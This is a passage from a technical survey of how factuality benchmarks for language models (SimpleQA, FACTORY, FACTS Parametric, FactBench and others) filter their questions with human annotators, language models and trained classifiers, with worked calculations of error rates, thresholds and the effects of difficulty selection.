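Wei and colleagues found 28 faulty questions in a sample of 1,000, so they put SimpleQA's error rate at about 3%. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 2% to 4%. One faulty question asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. Another asked when Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, but History.com and Wikipedia give different dates. A third asked what year an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the exhibition showed it in both 2014 and 2015.

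### Agreement by accident

The 3% estimate counts only faults that led to a mismatch. Two people can also agree on one reading of an ambiguous question by luck. Suppose that a question has two valid readings, and that each person independently chooses the more common one with probability $p$. The chance that the first two trainers agree, so that the question survives, is

$$P(\text{survives}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

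and the chance that the third trainer then disagrees with them is

$$P(\text{detected} \mid \text{survives}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

If both readings are equally natural, $p$ is 0.5, so half of such questions survive and the third trainer detects half of those that remain. If nine people in ten choose the same reading, 82% survive and the third trainer detects only 11% of those. The true share of SimpleQA questions with a second valid answer could therefore be several times the estimate.

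This matters less than it might seem, because a question that nine people in ten read the same way will rarely lead a careful person to the "wrong" answer. The 3% is better understood as how often a person who did everything right would still be marked wrong, which is arguably more useful for interpreting a model's score. It applies to models only if they tend to read questions the way people do.

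Trainers who share a source are much more likely to agree by accident, because their choices are no longer independent. If both trainers look up Nixon's retirement on Wikipedia, they will agree on the date and never learn that History.com has a different one. Wei and colleagues required the trainers' combined sources to include at least two different websites. But the second trainer could list up to three sources, so both trainers could still have relied on Wikipedia if one of them also cited another site. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

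### Editing machine-written prompts

Independent answering works for SimpleQA because the answers are short enough to compare. It is hardly practical for prompts that call for several paragraphs. Two experts would include different facts, so a difference between their answers wouldn't mean the prompt was faulty. Checking long answers is also slow. In *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), people who checked the claims in models' responses took about 12 minutes per sentence, a rate at which a 20-sentence answer would take four hours.

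For FACTORY, a set of prompts for measuring factual precision in long responses, Chen and colleagues at Meta had language models write the prompts and people correct them. They retrieved passages related to the titles of Wikipedia articles and had a model write questions from these passages. They instructed the model to avoid opinions, predictions, time-sensitive wording, and questions beginning with "why" or "how". Automatic filters then removed prompts that models found unanswerable from the retrieved passages, and easy prompts, on which Llama models reached a factual precision of 60% or more.

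The remaining prompts went to 39 human annotators, who edited or rejected them so that each one met five criteria:

- It seeks facts, and isn't, for example, hypothetical or a request for help with creative writing.
- It is self-contained, so that nobody needs extra context to tell what it means.
- Public, trustworthy information online can answer it.
- The expected response doesn't vary over time.
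- It doesn't try to elicit an unsafe response.

Annotators also had to give web addresses where they had found at least some relevant information. They weren't expected to cover every part of the prompt, but Chen and colleagues say the exercise improved the annotations. Annotators rejected prompts that needed a complete rewrite.

Annotators spent about five minutes on each prompt and edited or rejected around 20%, leaving 10,156. A further selection of the hardest prompts has 421. The 20% combines edits with rejections, so the number of rejected prompts can't be calculated from it. It also isn't comparable with the 14% in Natural Questions, because the model that wrote the prompts had instructions to avoid most of the faults.

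Asai and Choi had recommended editing ambiguous questions rather than just labeling them, because many need only a small change. But the quality of FACTORY's edits is hard to judge, because Chen and colleagues report neither how often annotators agreed nor an error estimate like SimpleQA's. An annotator who finds one relevant page also has no particular reason to check whether the question can be read another way.

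### Checking a proposed answer

FACTS Parametric, which Google released in December 2025, applies this kind of editing to short questions. It is one of four benchmarks that Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe. The questions reflect what many users want to know, though the builders chose the least common topics among those that qualified. Each question should have these properties:

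- It asks for a single fact.
- It has only one correct answer.
- It states or strongly implies the type of answer, such as a person or a date, and how specific the answer should be.
- The answer is short, but not a yes or no that a model could guess.
- The fact is stable, or the question gives a date.

Wikipedia also has to support the answer. The questions went through four stages:

1. Language models removed questions that lacked the properties above.
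2. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the remaining questions using web search. The builders kept a question only if a Wikipedia page among the search results supported Gemini's answer.
3. Five models with publicly available weights answered without search. The builders kept only questions on which none of them matched Gemini's answer.
4. Three human annotators checked each remaining question, along with Gemini's answer and the supporting page.

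The finished benchmark has 2,104 questions, half public and half private. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many questions survived each earlier stage, so readers can't tell how many were removed by people and how many by models.

Stage 3 raises the proportion of questions with wrong reference answers, which leaves many errors for the human check to remove. Suppose that 5% of Gemini's answers are wrong, and that all five models fail on 10% of the questions Gemini answers correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, 95 with a correct reference answer would survive. Nearly all of the 50 with a wrong one would survive too, because a model could match the reference only by making the same mistake. About a third of the surviving questions would then have a wrong reference answer, compared with 5% before stage 3. Stage 3 also raises the proportion of ambiguous questions that Gemini interpreted in an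 unusual way.

Annotators judged whether the answer was accurate and could use anything on the web to do so, not only the page supplied. They marked the answer inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if the annotators found no support for it, or if the matter was disputed. They also judged whether the question had all the required properties, and had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer. If a simple correction could fix a fault without changing what the user wanted to know, the annotator made it and a new annotator decided whether to accept the result. Otherwise the builders discarded the question.

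Having someone else review each correction is a sensible precaution that FACTORY's published procedure lacks. But the annotators saw Gemini's answer before they started. An annotator who sees "November 16, 2001" beside the question about the Harry Potter film can quickly confirm it and may never come across the premiere. One published example is the query "cristian mijares record", whose reference answer is 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. The query gives no date, so the answer will change if the boxer fights again.

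FACTS Search, a companion benchmark for models that can search the web, dealt with this more directly. Three raters checked whether the proposed answer was correct, whether a different answer could also be correct, and whether the answer was likely to change in the next five years. Only questions that all three raters passed on all three points stayed in the benchmark.

Requiring every rater to approve a question catches more faults but discards more good questions. If each rater independently notices a given fault half the time, three raters together catch $1 - 0.5^3$, or about 88%, of such faults. But if each wrongly objects to 5% of good questions, together they will discard $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%, of them. Raters won't be fully independent, though. For example, all three will probably miss a second correct answer that takes long research to find.

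The methods therefore have different blind spots:

| Fault | Label from the question alone | Independent second answer | Check of a proposed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks an opinion | Usually caught | Caught if the two people differ | Usually caught |
| Ambiguous only after research | Missed | Caught if the two people choose different readings | Caught if the annotator looks for other answers |
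| Sources contradict each other | Missed | Caught if the two people use different sources | Caught if the annotator looks beyond the page supplied |
| Answer changes over time | Caught if the wording shows it | Missed, unless someone asks about it | Caught if the annotator has to consider it |
| Reference answer is wrong | Not tested | Usually caught | Usually caught |

### Cost and incentives

One pass over the 307,373 training questions in Natural Questions took about 6,800 hours, at 80 seconds per question including the time spent finding answers. FACTORY's annotators spent between 850 and 1,060 hours on a set about a thirtieth of the size, depending on how many of the 20% they rejected. The SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric papers don't report times, but SimpleQA needed at least two people for every finished question and FACTS Parametric at least three. Human filtering is affordable for a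 few thousand questions, but it would be very expensive for the hundreds of thousands of prompts in a large collection of chatbot conversations, most of which a benchmark would discard.

The effort a task requires also affects how annotators answer. In Natural Questions, the page that came with a question had 131 paragraphs on average, and marking "no answer" was easier than reading them all. Asai and Choi found that annotators missed answers more often when they had to skim long documents. Annotators who see a proposed answer can save effort by approving it. FACTORY and FACTS Parametric removed some of that temptation by making annotators supply a web page as evidence, and SimpleQA removed nearly all of it by hiding the first answer.

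SimpleQA's writers seem to have found a different shortcut, which was to reuse the same question with different names. Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, 8 about the codes of Indian transport offices, and 7 about which episode of *South Park* contains a particular event. They blame misaligned incentives. This is plausible, because a writer who had found a subject on which the models failed could produce another acceptable question by changing the name of the town. But it is an inference, since OpenAI didn't release information about who wrote which question.

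Each of the 119 questions could satisfy all of SimpleQA's rules, so checking questions individually would not remove them. They make up 2.7% of the benchmark, and a model that happened to be accurate on Colombian local history could gain almost three percentage points from them. In a later clean-up, Haas and colleagues allowed only one question per source page, which removed 1,231 of the 4,326 questions. Limiting how many questions a writer may base on one page or template would have taken little effort and prevented much of this repetition.

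## Filtering by language models and trained classifiers

To select about 1,000 prompts from 294,333 chatbot prompts, *FactBench* (Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used language models for most of the sorting. Reading all 294,333 would take people about 6,500 hours at 80 seconds each, the pace of the Natural Questions annotators. People inspected only the few prompts that remained near the end.

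### From 294,333 prompts to 1,000

The prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and various chatbots. Bayat and colleagues took the first message of each conversation and used Llama 3 70B, a model with publicly available weights, to pick out the English ones. They removed duplicates and prompts with anonymized text. They also required at least 32 characters, which excludes "What is the capital of France?", at 30. The rest of the process went like this:

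| Step | Done by | Prompts left |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the data | Llama 3 70B and text matching | 294,333 |
| Drop prompts unlike any large group of others | Clustering algorithm | 151,631 |
| Keep prompts labeled "Factual" | Llama 3 70B | About 70,000 |
| Keep prompts with high usefulness scores | GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B | About 4,200 |
| Keep those that drew the most false or unverifiable claims, then inspect them | Automated fact-checking, then three of the authors | 1,000 |

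Only the labeling step and the final inspection mainly tested whether the answer could be checked. For the clustering step, Bayat and colleagues turned each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar prompts, and looked for dense groups of at least 100 prompts. They dropped the 48.5% of prompts that belonged to no group because they considered these too specific. But specific questions often have exact answers. For example, a question about who received the Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 would probably have been dropped.

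The usefulness step also favored general questions. Two models scored each prompt on how clear it was, how widely it applied, how much it would interest a broad audience, and whether a language model could reasonably answer it. To pass, a prompt needed an average of at least 4 out of 5 if the user had sent it to one of the strongest chatbots, such as GPT-4, and a 5 if the user had sent it to one of the weakest.

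Bayat and colleagues gave the scoring models one worked example, a question about why Los Angeles has so many kinds of palm tree and whether they are native. The question gets 4 for clarity, 2 for generality, 3 for relevance and 5 for feasibility, an average of 3.5. A real prompt with these scores would have missed every cut-off, even though a botanist could answer it. Clustering and usefulness scores together removed more than 200,000 prompts, while the labels removed about 82,000.

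### What "Factual" meant

Bayat and colleagues describe the labeling step as finding prompts whose responses Google Search results could verify. The instructions they gave Llama didn't mention search or evidence, though. They defined three labels:

- **Factual:** the prompt asks for objective facts about the world, to some degree, and needs no problem solving.
- **Faithful:** the response has to stay true to something in the prompt, as in a translation.
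- **Neither:** everything else.

The instructions also included labeled examples, among them these:

| Prompt | Label |
|---|---|
| "Who won the last World Cup of football?" | Factual |
| "What's the difference between GitHub and Git" | Factual |
| "Can you write me a blog post about George Washington?" | Factual |
| "Convert the following temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit: 25°C." | Faithful |
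| A question about which functional groups a molecule contains | Neither |
| "write a story about a cat that meowed all the time" | Neither |

A short-answer benchmark could easily score the temperature question, whose answer is 77°F, and a chemist could supply a reference answer for the molecule, but the benchmark couldn't score the blog post. Bayat and colleagues kept the blog post and rejected the other two because they wanted to measure factual precision, which requires responses with many claims about the world. A blog post about Washington can provide these as well as a biography can.

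None of the three definitions depends on how many answers would be acceptable. The question about the top ten restaurants in Tokyo asks for knowledge of the world and needs no problem solving, so it fits the definition of "Factual", and it was included in FactBench. Requests for travel itineraries are the most common kind in the finished benchmark, at 8.9%.

Bayat and colleagues don't report how often Llama's labels were right. Three of them inspected the selected prompts in several rounds to remove unsuitable ones, such as arithmetic problems and translations, but they don't report how many they found. That number would have given a rough estimate of how many unsuitable prompts the filter let through, but not of how many good prompts were among the 54% that Llama rejected, because they inspected only prompts that the earlier steps had kept.

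### Filtering FactBench a second time

Some of the same researchers returned to FactBench in 2025 for VERIFACT. Because they wanted to measure recall, Liu and colleagues had to remove prompts that were acceptable in the original benchmark. They gave GPT-4o a definition of a divergent question: one with "no specific answer" that exercises the ability to think broadly and encourages a wide range of responses. GPT-4o had to reply yes or no for each prompt. Liu and colleagues supplied examples, including these:

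| Prompt | Divergent? |
|---|---|
| "What are some young soccer talents from lesser known teams?" | Yes |
| "Example of a lawsuit filed in a court of law for police misconduct" | Yes |
| "can i play cross platform fortnite" | No |
| "Why do we use 3-point belts?" | No |
| "How was the Super Mario Brothers 3 shortcut found?" | No |

These examples are better suited to measuring recall than the definition is. Naming a lawsuit takes no creative thinking, and evidence can confirm that the lawsuit exists, but two good answers might share no facts because thousands of lawsuits would qualify. Good answers about seat belts will mostly make the same points, even if each takes a paragraph.

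Liu and colleagues also told GPT-4o to answer yes whenever the input wasn't a question. This removes greetings, role-play and requests for stories without the need to describe each of them, but it also removes requests for facts phrased as commands.

Liu and colleagues set aside 14 of FactBench's 1,000 prompts for a pilot study before filtering. GPT-4o's filtering and a further inspection by people then cut the other 986 to 649, a loss of about a third, even though the benchmark had already been through four rounds of automated selection and a manual check. Bayat and colleagues weren't measuring recall, so most of the 337 removed prompts were presumably not mistakes on their part. Liu and colleagues also filtered divergent questions out of the prompts they took from Reddit, which left 447, but they don't report how many they removed.

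They give no accuracy figure for the filter. They also do not separate the prompts that GPT-4o rejected from those that people rejected, or say whether the inspectors looked at GPT-4o's rejections.

In the same paper, they did compare GPT-4o with people on another task, judging whether a claim taken out of a response was missing needed context. They again gave GPT-4o definitions and examples, but its kappa with the human labels was only 0.34, and it found 62.5% of the claims that people had flagged. This suggests that a clear definition and a few examples aren't enough to make a model's labels trustworthy. It doesn't measure the filter's accuracy, though, because spotting missing context may well be harder than spotting a divergent question.

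Liu and colleagues dealt with the weak agreement by combining three models and flagging a claim if any of them did. That made sense because a false alarm only led to an unnecessary revision. A false alarm in the filter for divergent questions removes a usable question from the benchmark.

### Training a smaller classifier

Running a large language model on every prompt gets expensive when there are millions. Rosset, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Researchy Questions*, had 15.7 million questions from a commercial search engine's logs. Their goal was the reverse of a factuality benchmark's: they wanted questions that call for research and have several defensible answers, such as whether non-violent prisoners should be released to reduce overcrowding. But the sorting problem is the same, and they solved it in three steps:

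1. They drew a random sample of 200,000 questions and had GPT-3 label each one factoid or non-factoid, after showing it a few examples.
2. They trained BERT-large, a much smaller language model, to reproduce these labels. For any question, the trained classifier returns a score, with higher scores for questions that look more like the non-factoid ones.
3. They ran the classifier on all 15.7 million questions and kept those that scored at least 0.75, about 1 million.

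GPT-3 therefore labeled only 1.3% of the questions. The drawback is that the classifier learns whatever GPT-3 did, including its mistakes.

Rosset and colleagues report how often questions at each stage began with particular words. Combined with the totals, these figures give the approximate share of questions that the classifier kept as non-factoid:

| First word | Questions before | Kept as non-factoid | Share kept |
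|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 983,000 | 334,000 | 34% |
| What | 1,915,000 | 213,000 | 11% |
| Should | 83,000 | 5,900 | 7% |
| How | 5,385,000 | 294,000 | 5% |
| Who | 749,000 | 9,000 | 1% |
| When | 790,000 | 4,400 | 0.6% |

The small shares for "who" and "when" are unsurprising. If the builder of a factuality benchmark used this classifier in reverse, discarding the million non-factoid questions and keeping the rest, the benchmark would lose a third of its "why" questions, many of which have settled answers, and keep 93% of the questions that start with "should", many of which ask for opinions.

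Rosset and colleagues noticed part of this problem. The questions that passed the first classifier often looked like requests for explanations or instructions and generally had one correct answer. So they trained a second classifier, on labels from ChatGPT, to find questions that need to be broken into sub-questions. It kept only 146,000 of the million. After they removed duplicates, GPT-4 scored the remaining 102,000 for faults such as ambiguity and loaded wording, and about 96,000 went into the dataset.

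Another ready-made classifier is nf-cats, which Bolotova and colleagues trained on their taxonomy of non-factoid questions. It is based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. To get non-factoid questions for testing Typed-RAG, Lee and colleagues ran nf-cats on six datasets built from Wikipedia, including Natural Questions, and discarded everything it classed as factoid. They then applied hand-written patterns and ended up with 945 questions.

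All six datasets come with reference answers, so a builder who used nf-cats to remove non-factoid questions would have discarded questions that already had one. Removing only the questions it classifies as "debate" or "experience" should discard fewer, but some would still be odd ones to remove. Lee and colleagues' example of a debate question asks what kind of performers a South Korean reality show, *I Can See Your Voice*, gives a chance at stardom, which looks like an ordinary factual question with a long introduction.

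### Choosing a threshold

A classifier that returns a score has an advantage over one that returns only yes or no, because the builder can decide how strict to be. A stricter filter lets through fewer unsuitable questions but discards more questions that the benchmark could have scored.

Take a made-up set of 1,000 questions, of which 600 are scorable and 400 are unsuitable. A classifier gives each question a score from 0 to 1, and tends to give higher scores to unsuitable questions, but the two groups overlap:

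| Score | Scorable questions | Unsuitable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 420 | 20 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 110 | 50 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 50 | 110 |
| 0.75 or more | 20 | 220 |

If the builder removes every question that scores 0.50 or more, 70 scorable questions go and 70 unsuitable ones stay. Other thresholds give different results:

| Remove questions that score at least | Wrongly removed | Wrongly kept | Unsuitable share of the questions left |
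|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 180 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.50 | 70 | 70 | 12% |
| 0.75 | 20 | 180 | 24% |

No threshold gets rid of both errors. Only a better classifier, with less overlap between the groups, can do that. Which threshold is best depends on how bad each error is. Let $c_k$ be the cost of a wrongly kept question and $c_r$ the cost of a wrongly removed one, and suppose that the score $p$ is an accurate probability that the question is unsuitable. Keeping the question has an expected cost of $p\,c_k$, and removing it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_r$. The builder should therefore remove it when

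$$p > \frac{c_r}{c_k + c_r}$$

The threshold is 1/4 if wrongly keeping a question is three times as bad as wrongly removing one, and 3/4 if the reverse is true.

Rosset and colleagues kept questions with high scores instead of removing them, so their threshold of 0.75 was strict. It would be the right choice if letting in a factoid question were three times as bad as losing a non-factoid one. That is reasonable with 15.7 million questions to choose from, but Liu and colleagues started with 986 and had more reason to worry about losing good ones.

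Builders rarely know whether a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance. Rosset and colleagues set their threshold by inspection, at a level above which they were satisfied that the questions were non-factoid. This is a sensible way to find questions that were wrongly kept, but finding those that were wrongly removed also requires reading questions from below the threshold.

A threshold that works on one source may fail on another. At 0.50, the made-up classifier keeps 88% of scorable questions and 17.5% of unsuitable ones. Suppose the 1,000 prompts come from chatbot conversations and only 15% are scorable, which is roughly the share of factoid questions that Ceron and colleagues' figures imply. The filter would then keep about 132 scorable prompts and 149 unsuitable ones, so more than half of the result would be unsuitable even though the classifier's error rates had not changed.

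A second filter with the same error rates would reduce the unsuitable share to 18%, but it would also remove another 15 or so scorable prompts. This helps explain why builders who work with chat logs use several filters in a row. But the calculation assumes that the filters make independent mistakes. If both are language models that classify the Tokyo question as an ordinary factual one, the second adds little.

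### Generating only questions that can be scored

A builder can avoid much of the filtering by having a language model write suitable questions from the start. FACTORY's builders instructed a model to avoid opinions and predictions. More recently, in *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two new sets of 131 questions in the format of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions whose current version has models choose between a true answer and a false one. Each new question had one objectively true answer and one objectively false one. A second model checked which answers were true, and then the researchers checked them against written sources.

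One set consists of factual questions that can't be answered yes or no, which Namjoo and colleagues call open-ended. The other consists of yes/no questions about misconceptions. Both are easy to score because the format requires a true answer and a false one from the start. This requirement can rule out existing questions. TruthfulQA originally had 817 questions, but 27 had no suitable false answer, so the two-choice version has 790.

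Generated questions may not resemble what people want to know, because nobody asked them. Another problem is that true and false answers often differ in style, as Namjoo and colleagues found. In the benchmark HaluEval QA, where a language model wrote the false answers, they average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. Given a random true answer and a random false one, a simple classifier could tell which was true 97% of the time without seeing the question. It used only six features of each answer, such as its length and the number of negative words.

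The same figure was 71% for TruthfulQA, whose true answers contain more negations than its false ones, partly because denying a misconception usually requires a "not". To show that these features are unrelated to truth, Namjoo and colleagues had the model write the misconception set with the usual style reversed. The six-feature classifier, trained on TruthfulQA, then got all 131 pairs wrong.

They corrected this with another threshold filter. They removed the pairs that most reinforced the pattern until the 71% figure fell to a chosen level, then put back any pairs they could without exceeding it. Of the 790 pairs, 598 remained at a threshold of 60%, 476 at 53% and 401 at 51%. They recommend the set of 476. Benchmarks that have a model write its own answer avoid this problem, because the model has no pair of answers to compare.

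### Checking the filter's rejections

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Exposure in the Chinese Web*, a different team from VERIFACT's, compared a language model's filtering decisions with human judgments. They wanted factual yes/no questions from 307,706 real queries to Sogou, a Chinese search engine. The Chinese model DeepSeek sorted the queries in three steps:

1. **Is it a yes/no question?** "Is 39.5 a fever?" is one. A query about how to sleep without coughing isn't.
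2. **Can facts settle it?** DeepSeek rejected questions whose answers depend on personal feelings, individual differences or particular circumstances.
3. **What is the answer?** DeepSeek read a web passage that human annotators had already rated as fully answering the query, and labeled the answer yes, no or uncertain. It had to rely on the passage alone.

The finished dataset has 12,161 queries, about 4% of the original number. Restricting it to yes/no questions makes the answers easy to grade but also easy to guess. It can also hide complexity, as in the paper's example of a question about whether malnutrition causes myopia. The passage states that malnutrition can increase the risk, but the reference answer is simply "yes".

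Three annotators checked samples from each step, and the researchers compared the majority's judgment with DeepSeek's. Agreement was about 95% for the first and third steps, each tested on 100 queries. The second step was tested on 50 factual and 50 non-factual queries, and DeepSeek classified all of the factual ones correctly but got 24 of the non-factual ones wrong.

It isn't entirely clear which error this was. The paper's wording is that 24 non-factual queries "were incorrectly labeled as factual", which would make them wrongly kept. But the researchers responded by excluding every query that DeepSeek had labeled non-factual, and this would do nothing about unsuitable queries with the factual label. Their response makes more sense if the two groups of 50 were based on DeepSeek's labels, and 24 of the 50 queries that it had rejected were really factual. The difference matters a lot:

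| | If the 24 were wrongly kept | If the 24 were wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of this sample's "factual" labels that were right | 50 of 74 (68%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| Share of its "non-factual" labels that were right | 26 of 26 (100%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Effect on the dataset | Many unsuitable queries | Few unsuitable queries, but many good ones lost |

On the second interpretation, the researchers were right to trust the factual label, since 50 correct labels out of 50 make an error rate above about 6% unlikely. But with 48% of its rejections wrong, the filter would have lost about a third of all the factual queries if DeepSeek rejected as many queries as it kept. Inspecting the finished dataset would not have revealed this loss, because the missing queries aren't in it.

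Ceron and colleagues' classifier is the only other 2026 filter described here with a reported accuracy. It matched human labels 84% of the time, but that overall figure isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek's results because it depends on the mix of queries in the test. Builders would learn more from checking separate samples of the questions the filter kept and the questions it removed. At 80 seconds per question, the time Natural Questions took, one person could check 100 of each in about four and a half hours.

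## Unsuitable questions that pass the filter

Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidate questions are divergent, and a filter removes 90% of those but also wrongly removes 10% of the 700 suitable questions. The benchmark would then contain 30 divergent questions and 630 suitable ones, so about 4.5% of its 660 questions would be unsuitable.

More generally, let $u$ be the unsuitable share of the candidates, $c$ the share of unsuitable questions that the filter catches, and $w$ the share of suitable questions that it wrongly removes. The unsuitable share of the finished benchmark is

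$$\frac{u(1-c)}{u(1-c) + (1-u)(1-w)}$$

The harm done by 30 unsuitable questions depends on whether they affect all models alike. Suppose a model gets 80% of the 630 suitable questions right, and the grader also accepts 40% of its answers to the unsuitable ones. Its score is (504 + 12)/660, or 78.2%. If every model lost about two points, the ranking would stay the same. But a second model with the same knowledge might decline to answer questions such as which city is the best to live in, and get no credit for any of the 30. It would score 76.4% and look less accurate than the first, though the two differ only on questions that have no right answer.

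### Difficulty selection

The 4.5% figure is for a builder who keeps every question that passes the filter. Many builders keep only the questions on which models do badly, since a benchmark that every model passes can't rank them. Models fail more often on questions that nobody could mark fairly, so this selection raises the share of such questions, just as it raises the share of wrong reference answers.

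Suppose 5% of 1,000 prompts are subjective, and models fail 60% of the subjective prompts and 10% of the rest. They fail 30 subjective prompts and 95 others. If a benchmark includes only the failed prompts, 30 of its 125 prompts, or 24%, are subjective.

The calculation is simpler with odds. If $s$ is the subjective share before selection and $s'$ the share afterwards, and $f_s$ and $f_o$ are the failure rates on subjective and ordinary prompts, then

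$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{f_s}{f_o}$$

The odds that a prompt is subjective start at 5 to 95, and multiplying them by the ratio of failure rates, 6, gives odds of 30 to 95 among the failures. The ratio grows as models improve. If models fail only 2% of ordinary prompts but still fail 60% of subjective ones, the ratio is 30 and the subjective share of the failures rises to 61%. A selection procedure that worked tolerably well with older models could therefore collect mostly bad prompts with newer ones.

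### Opinions in FactBench

FactBench's builders selected for difficulty with a measure they call the hallucination score. Bayat and colleagues calculated it for the responses that chatbots had given in the original conversations, and took the 1,000 highest-scoring prompts from about 4,200 candidates before their final inspection. For a response $R$, the score is

$$H(R) = \frac{|US| + 0.5\,|UD|}{\sqrt{|V|}}$$

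$V$ is the set of claims the method tries to verify. $US$ contains the unsupported claims, which the method judges incorrect, and $UD$ contains the undecidable ones, which the search results can't settle.

The weight of 0.5 comes from a manual check in which two annotators examined 570 undecidable claims from 100 responses and found that 57% were factual and 43% were not. Counting each undecidable claim as half an error is therefore reasonable on average, but it makes less sense for an opinion, which isn't an error.

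Opinions can get into the calculation because the extraction step discards questions, instructions and disclaimers but keeps statements that may be subjective or need context. One example from Bayat and colleagues is the statement that two graphics cards differ only slightly in memory bandwidth. To verify it, a grader needs both bandwidths and some idea of what counts as a slight difference.

These made-up responses show what the formula rewards:

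| Response | Claims | Unsupported | Undecidable | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer about a historical event | 16 | 2 | 0 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| List of recommended laptops | 16 | 0 | 8 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| Long travel itinerary | 64 | 4 | 8 | 8/8 = 1.00 |

The laptop list contains no known falsehoods, but it scores twice as high as the historical answer, which contains two. The itinerary has the same weighted error rate as the historical answer, 12.5%, but also scores twice as high because it is four times as long. Bayat and colleagues divide by the square root of the number of claims so that many true statements don't mask the errors in a long response, but this also makes the score favor prompts that draw long responses. Travel itineraries, recipes, and graphics-card and music recommendations make up 17.8% of the finished benchmark. Some of that share presumably reflects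 what people ask chatbots, so it doesn't prove that the formula is responsible.

FACTORY (Chen et al.) examined FactBench's hard tier, the 532 prompts that users had sent to the strongest chatbots, for opinion-seeking questions. About 85 of the prompts (16%) contained words related to subjective opinions, such as "best" and "top". The paper concludes that part of the tier's difficulty may come from subjectivity, since claims without clear evidence count against a model even when the prompt isn't hard.

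The 16% is only a rough estimate, because counting words can err in both directions. A question about who won the Oscar for Best Actress contains "best" but has a factual answer. "Recommend some restaurants in Fuzhou City", an example from Bayat and colleagues, contains neither word. Chen and colleagues' example of a subjective prompt, which asks for the strongest countries in the video game *Civilization 5*, also contains neither, although their full list of words may have caught it.

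The figure also doesn't show that selecting for difficulty raised the proportion of opinion-seeking prompts, because Chen and colleagues didn't count the same words in the 4,200 candidates. If 16% of the candidates also contained those words, selection didn't make them more common.

Chen and colleagues also had human annotators check 100 sentences from each of six models, and found factual precision of about 85% on FactBench's hard tier. Precision was mostly over 90% on LongFact, an older set of prompts written by a language model. If precision on the hard tier's ordinary prompts were also 90%, it would have to average about 59% on the subjective 16% to bring the overall figure down to 85%. That is low but not implausible, so subjectivity could explain much of the gap, though nobody has measured its effect directly.

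Subjective wording can also affect how models compare. On FactBench, Llama 3.1 405B had lower factual precision than the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B in all three tiers:

| Tier | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 70.07% | 68.59% |
| Moderate | 75.76% | 75.05% |
| Easy | 89.30% | 86.57% |

The larger model made a smaller proportion of unsupported claims but more undecidable ones. Bayat and colleagues read 30 cases where the gap was widest and found that the larger model used more adjectives such as "solid" and "well-known". For example, both models recommended the same guidebook to the Debian operating system. The 70B model called it a guidebook of Debian basics, which the search results supported. The 405B model called it a solid foundation for understanding the basics, and the grader marked this undecidable because a reviewer had said the book lacked depth.

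A classifier labeled 9.4% of the 405B model's claims subjective, compared with 7.5% of the 70B model's. This 1.9-point difference could account for the average precision gap of about 1.4 points if most of the extra subjective claims ended up undecidable. Which model ranks higher also depends on the checking method. Factcheck-GPT, which uses a language model's own knowledge when it finds no evidence, scored the 405B model higher in the hard tier, at 83.77% to 82.82%.

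Prompts that ask for recommendations can still reveal real errors. When Bayat and colleagues asked for restaurants in Fuzhou, GPT-4o replied with a list that they describe as fully hallucinated. Gemini 1.5 Pro replied with questions about cuisine, budget and location, which was arguably the best response. But factual precision excludes responses that don't answer the prompt, so Gemini got no credit. Removing the prompt would make the benchmark cleaner but would also remove a case where a model invented information a user might have relied on.

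FACTORY also selected prompts for difficulty, but people checked the prompts after the first selection and could remove faulty ones that it had made more common. After that check, FACTORY made a second selection to get the 421 prompts in its hard set. If 1% of the 10,156 checked prompts were still faulty, and half of those ended up in the hard set, they would make up about 12% of it.

Chen and colleagues have some evidence that the difficulty is mostly genuine. They took 100 prompts from the hard set and replaced each with simpler questions about the people, places and things it named. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on these, but still worse than on other benchmarks, which suggests that they knew little about the subjects. But fewer web pages cover obscure subjects, so some of the claims counted against the models may have been true.

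### Ambiguous questions

An ambiguous question can look like a hard one if the model interprets it differently from the person who wrote the reference answer. AmbigQA, a 2020 study, found multiple answers to over half of the Google queries it sampled. Its questions include how many career sacks the American football player Clay Matthews has. The answer is 69.5 for Clay Matthews Jr. and 91.5 for Clay Matthews III. If the reference answer included only one of these numbers, a grader would mark a model wrong for giving the other.

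The same study contains a real but mild case of difficulty selection. Min and colleagues think the test set has more ambiguous questions than the development set (56% against 51%) because the original dataset deliberately put more difficult questions in its test set. With about 2,000 questions in each set, chance would not usually produce a difference this large. The odds that a question is ambiguous are about 1.2 times as high in the test set as in the development set, far less than the factor of 6 in the made-up example.

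*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested recent models on 1,000 AmbigQA items, 575 of them ambiguous, and found that they generally still did worse on the ambiguous ones. This was true even when the models received relevant Wikipedia passages, so missing knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A benchmark builder who keeps the questions that models fail is therefore still likely to collect too many ambiguous ones.

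SimpleQA also selected for difficulty, since its writers had to find questions that at least one model got wrong. When Haas and colleagues made SimpleQA Verified in 2025, they first cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,218 by removing duplicates, rebalancing the topics and respecting website owners' restrictions on the use of their pages. When choosing between similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly.

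Then they looked for conflicting sources, using several models with web search along with the web pages that the original writers had cited. The remaining steps went like this:

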